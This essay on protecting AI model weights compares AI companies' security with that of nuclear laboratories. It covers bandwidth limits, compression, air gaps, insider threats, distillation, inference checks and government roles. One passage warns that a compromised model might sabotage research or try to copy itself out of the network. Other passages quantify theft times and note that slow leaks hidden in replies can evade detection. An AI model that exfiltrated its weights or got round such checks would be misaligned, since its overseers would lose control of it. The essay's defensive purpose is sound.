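A single dimension of a warhead can be secret, so a classified network has to stop even tiny leaks. Model weights are useful to a thief mainly in bulk. RAND was unsure whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be worth protecting, but warned that a quarter might be dangerous because some models consist of partly separate components. A company can therefore protect its weights considerably by limiting how much data leaves, without having to understand that data.

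A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief who can send r bits per second would need 8 × 10¹² / r seconds to copy it.

The thief might be able to make the file smaller. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, given enough computing power to repair the model afterwards. That estimate starts from weights stored at two bytes each. The model here uses one byte per weight, so it would shrink about 8 to 50 times, to between 20 GB and 125 GB. The paper's main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the upper estimate is especially uncertain for a much larger model.

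The table shows how long a thief would need to steal the full model or the 125 GB version, if the thief could use the whole capacity of the route and nobody noticed. The public service is hypothetical and produces a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at two bytes each.

| Route out | Capacity | Full model, 1 TB | Compressed, 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast network link | 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
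| Public service | 16 megabits a second | 6 days | 17 hours |
| Slow network link | 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 12 days |
| RAND's SL5 limit | 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2.5 months |
| RAND's SL4 example | 50 GB a year | 20 years | 2.5 years |

Slowing the thief down gives the company more time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume that the company has the same probability p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 5 percent, a thief on the slow link has less than a 1 percent chance of getting the full model, but about a 55 percent chance of getting the compressed one. A limit that seems safe for the original file may therefore be far too high if the thief compresses it.

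RAND therefore advised companies to leave a large margin by assuming that the useful size of their weights was at most a tenth of the actual size. For the model here, five percent of that reduced size would be 5 GB a year. At that rate, a thief would need 25 years to get the 125 GB version out. Even the 20 GB version would take four years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

For a model of this size, RAND's SL5 limit allows twelve times as much data as its SL4 example. The two limits can apply together, because the SL4 limit covers continuous connections and the SL5 limit also counts disks and documents. But 50 GB a month is not a safe allowance by itself, and the people approving each export would have to provide most of the protection.

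The hypothetical public service would use up 50 GB in about seven hours. People could not review its output either. At three words for every four tokens, it would produce 750,000 words a second, or 45 million a minute. If each person read 250 words a minute, the company would need 180,000 people reading at every moment. With 40-hour weeks, it would have to employ about 750,000 people, or twice as many if it copied Livermore's requirement for a second reviewer.

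### The laboratories' controls at an AI company

Separate logins and storage would be the easiest of the laboratories' controls to copy. The company would give the weights their own file system, on machines that accept no password or stored key from the office network. Thiergart and colleagues allow no direct network connection between enclaves at different sites. This is stricter than the laboratories' practice, since a designer at Livermore can log in to a classified machine at Los Alamos.

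The main cost is duplicated equipment. A company often wants to use the same expensive processors for research one day and for customers the next. It could switch them between networks only if the processors kept no data, which is how Sandia was able to switch the middle section of Red Storm.

A company that rents its computers also faces a risk from its cloud provider's staff, who may be able to get physical access to the machines that hold its weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate spies should cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic requires its cloud providers to use equivalent security controls, including protection against insiders. The laboratories have usually avoided this risk by running their classified computers themselves, though the NNSA's new cloud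 may change that.

A one-way link for imports could handle the volume of data well. RAND mentions a rumor that the training data for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, exceeded 10 TB. Ten terabytes could cross a 10-gigabit link in a little over two hours. Checking that much data would be much harder, since one person would need about 55,000 working years to read it, assuming six bytes a word.

The draft standard therefore requires software to screen everything in a physically separate staging area, and people to examine at least a sample of what the software flags. The screening is meant to catch text or code planted to make the model misbehave later, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. A one-way link would thus keep the weights in but would not ensure that the model is trustworthy, and the laboratories' links have the same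 limitation.

Reviewed export is practical for research papers, charts and summaries of experiments. The reviewer's job is easier in one respect than at Livermore, where a derivative classifier may have to find one secret number in a long table. A reviewer guarding weights mostly needs to notice when a file is larger than it should be. A table of a million measurements can hide 400 kilobytes, so a thief would need roughly 300,000 such tables to take even the 125 GB version of the model.

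The company's research methods are harder to isolate than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such knowledge exists in code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation. A nuclear laboratory has the same problem when a consultant types classified facts into an ordinary email. A rival who learned the methods would still need the computing power to train a model, so protecting the weights remains worthwhile.

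A ban on portable media is even more important for weights than it was for weapon codes in the 1990s. Wen Ho Lee used ten tapes to copy less than a thousandth as much data as a 1 TB model contains. A model that size now fits on a thumb-sized flash drive, and network limits don't stop someone from carrying that drive out. For SL5, RAND recommends that any storage device leaving the isolated network should hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 10 GB, slightly more than a two-layer DVD holds.

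But a company must sometimes move a whole model between sites. The draft standard requires encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed an enclave's data limit, much as OpenAI sent o3 to Los Alamos in locked briefcases. A 1 TB drive delivered in a day averages 93 megabits a second, far faster than the slow link in the table. These deliveries would be the largest authorized route for data to leave the enclave, so the company would have to track every drive. It would probably have far fewer than Los Alamos, which had 87,000 pieces of media in 2003.

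Encryption makes a stolen drive useless only if the thief lacks the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so no practical limit on the amount of outgoing data would stop it from leaking. The standard deals with this by keeping keys in secure hardware on the AI processors, where even the computers that contain those processors can't read them.

Cleared staff are the hardest part of the laboratories' system to reproduce. The government can investigate applicants for a Q clearance using powers and records that a company does not have. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of private vetting, with interviews of applicants and their references for the most sensitive jobs. Only people at the highest level could enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this is good enough.

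The company could compensate by giving access to very few people. For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 50 people should work directly with weights on an isolated network and no more than 20 should be able to copy them. By comparison, about 3,800 people used the classified network at Los Alamos in 2009. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit all access to a few dozen people, while others thought that limit was unnecessary or impractical.

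### Storage, training, research and public service

The laboratories' approach is best suited to storing model weights. A backup copy that nobody is using needs no outgoing connection and can be locked away with little inconvenience. This helps only if every other copy has similar protection, since a thief will choose the least protected one.

Training also works in an enclave if it all happens at one site. A great deal of data goes in, and the main product, the weights, can stay inside. However, if a company trains one model at several sites, the processors have to exchange large updates as they work, which the enclaves' data limits would prevent. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media for some kinds of training, but they concede that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules. A company might then have to build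 one very large secure site instead of several smaller ones.

Internal research is a less clear case. A researcher reading the model's answers at 250 words a minute receives about 90 bits a second. If a thousand researchers each spent 2,000 hours a year reading answers, about 80 GB would leave the enclave annually, or 8 percent of the size of the weights. That is not far above RAND's 5 percent example, but further above a limit with a proper margin for compression.

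AI agents would be much harder to accommodate because they can read and write all day at high speed. This matters because Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research. They suggest processing the model's output inside the enclave and sending out only what the rest of the network needs. For example, the strongest model could write a short plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the enclave could carry it out. That would save a lot of bandwidth, but the company would lose some of the benefit of its best model.

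An AI company could not serve the public from the isolated network, because that network cannot have an outside connection and customers need answers within seconds. Livermore can let outside collaborators use the Collaboration Zone because the warhead data is stored elsewhere. The closest equivalent for an AI company is to serve weaker models from an open tier and keep the strongest ones on the isolated network, but then it could not sell access to those.

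If the company does want to sell that access, it could try to build the special hardware that RAND described. Thiergart and colleagues found that existing AI processors do not meet their requirements. For example, the security of Nvidia's Blackwell processors depends partly on the host computer, and commercial suppliers do not promise protection against physical attacks.

Another approach is to check the model's replies automatically. A thief who controls a server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate server that reruns the model with the same input and the same random numbers, then checks whether the model could plausibly have produced each token of the reply. Hiding data requires changing some tokens, so the check can detect a thief who hides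 a lot of it.

Rinberg and colleagues estimated that their checks would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200. Compressing the model to 125 GB would cut that to about 25 days, so the company would still have to react fairly quickly. The checking server also needs its own copy of the model, which the company would have to protect too.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a related test that a company can apply after every reply without the risk of false alarms building up. Some attacks that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, the hypothetical service would take more than eight years to leak the full model and about one year to leak the 125 GB version. The test would have many more chances to detect the leak during that time, because the service would produce 250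 replies of 500 tokens in about an eighth of a second. The test would do little to stop the theft of a password or an encryption key.

These checks make serving a model to the public safer, but they do not isolate the system. RAND's researchers did not think ordinary commercial products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company that serves its best model to the public accepts a risk that the laboratories do not take with warhead data.

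### Would it slow research too much?

Many researchers write a few lines of code, run them on a model and change them a minute later. The draft standard forbids this inside the enclaves, where all code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. Among RAND's experts, the most controversial measures were those that reduced productivity and collaboration, and the experts' estimates of the costs varied widely.

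The standard allows quick, informal programming on the rest of the air-gapped network, where code cannot access the protected weights. This would help people who only need the model's answers, but it would not do much for research that examines the weights themselves, such as work on how a model represents information, because that has to happen in an enclave. Some of this research is meant to make AI safer, and a company should count the delay to it as a drawback.

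If a company isolates its models and its rivals do not, the delay may cause it to fall behind and lose customers. The task force's plan to prepare now and switch on SL5 later reduces this risk, but somebody could steal the weights in the meantime. The company also can't postpone everything, because secure buildings and new processors take years to develop.

### Software updates

AI companies change their software constantly, and an air gap slows every change. The laboratories have the same problem, and it matters more now that AI models are so good at finding software flaws.

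RAND recommends putting as little software as possible near the weights, as do Thiergart and colleagues. An enclave with a few simple programs needs fewer updates than an office network. But RAND warned that popular machine-learning software depends on so many other programs that it would probably fail a strict security review, and that securing or replacing it would take a great deal of work. Most of this work would come at the start, but the company would still have to test each urgent fix before installing it. RAND's SL4 measures also include a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights.

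A company can tolerate some delay in repairing a flaw that an attacker cannot easily reach. But even on an isolated network, it should not leave flaws unrepaired for months, because a disloyal employee or a malicious file may already be inside.

### Insiders

Wen Ho Lee had a Q clearance, and stronger separation between the network and the internet would not have stopped him. AI companies have an advantage over the laboratories in protecting against insiders, because a researcher can use a model without opening the file that contains its weights, while a weapon designer has to read a drawing to use it. Scientists at Los Alamos already use o3 this way, and the same arrangement would suit most employees of an AI company.

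A few people will still need more access, including some engineers and the researchers who study the weights. For them, the company can require two people to approve an action and have the computers enforce this rule, for instance by giving each person half of a key. This would make theft much harder for one person acting alone, though two people could still conspire, or one could approve a colleague's request without looking closely.

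The model itself could also behave like a disloyal insider. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a badly trained or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the network. The data limits would also apply to the model. But a capable model may know more about the software around it than its human supervisors do, and the standard's first draft has no measures specifically for this danger.

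### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can ask a public model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. An air gap around the weights does not prevent this, because the competitor does not need access to them. According to Brown and colleagues, models made this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. RAND recommends limiting how many questions each customer can ask and watching for suspicious patterns across many accounts.

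Those measures will slow a competitor, but a somewhat worse copy may still be valuable, or dangerous if misused. Keeping the best model inside the company is a much stronger defense, since outsiders would have no answers to train a copy on. The company would also have to guard the model's answers, and the draft standard treats the outputs of the most sensitive models as assets that need protection.

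Distillation is therefore a good reason not to rely on isolation alone for a public model. The weights are still worth protecting, because someone who steals them gets the complete model at once, and can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring.

### Company-run or government-run

Most people who doubt that companies can reach SL5 alone have asked for government help rather than a government takeover. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, another online post, favors a partnership between government and industry. It estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and a huge investment, more than a company could justify commercially.

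Government agencies could help companies by vetting employees more thoroughly and warning the companies about particular spies. Government contractors can also buy encryption equipment certified by the National Security Agency, which Thiergart and colleagues consider better than commercial equipment. A government-run site would have all of this from the start.

The same post warns that government involvement carries its own risks. For example, officials who control the building could also gain control over what the model is used for. Foreign researchers might also lose access, as they do on the laboratories' classified tier.

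The laboratories' history gives little reason to think that government supervision would be enough, since the NNSA's local office missed the open ports in the Quintana case. But the draft standard has a similar weakness, because it lets a company's facilities be approved by its own chief security officer, who works for people who want to release the next model quickly.

An outside evaluator would help in either case. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law with security requirements for model weights, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The law would require AI companies to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would keep them from choosing the most lenient one. The evaluator would need permission to enter the secure rooms and try to take something out.
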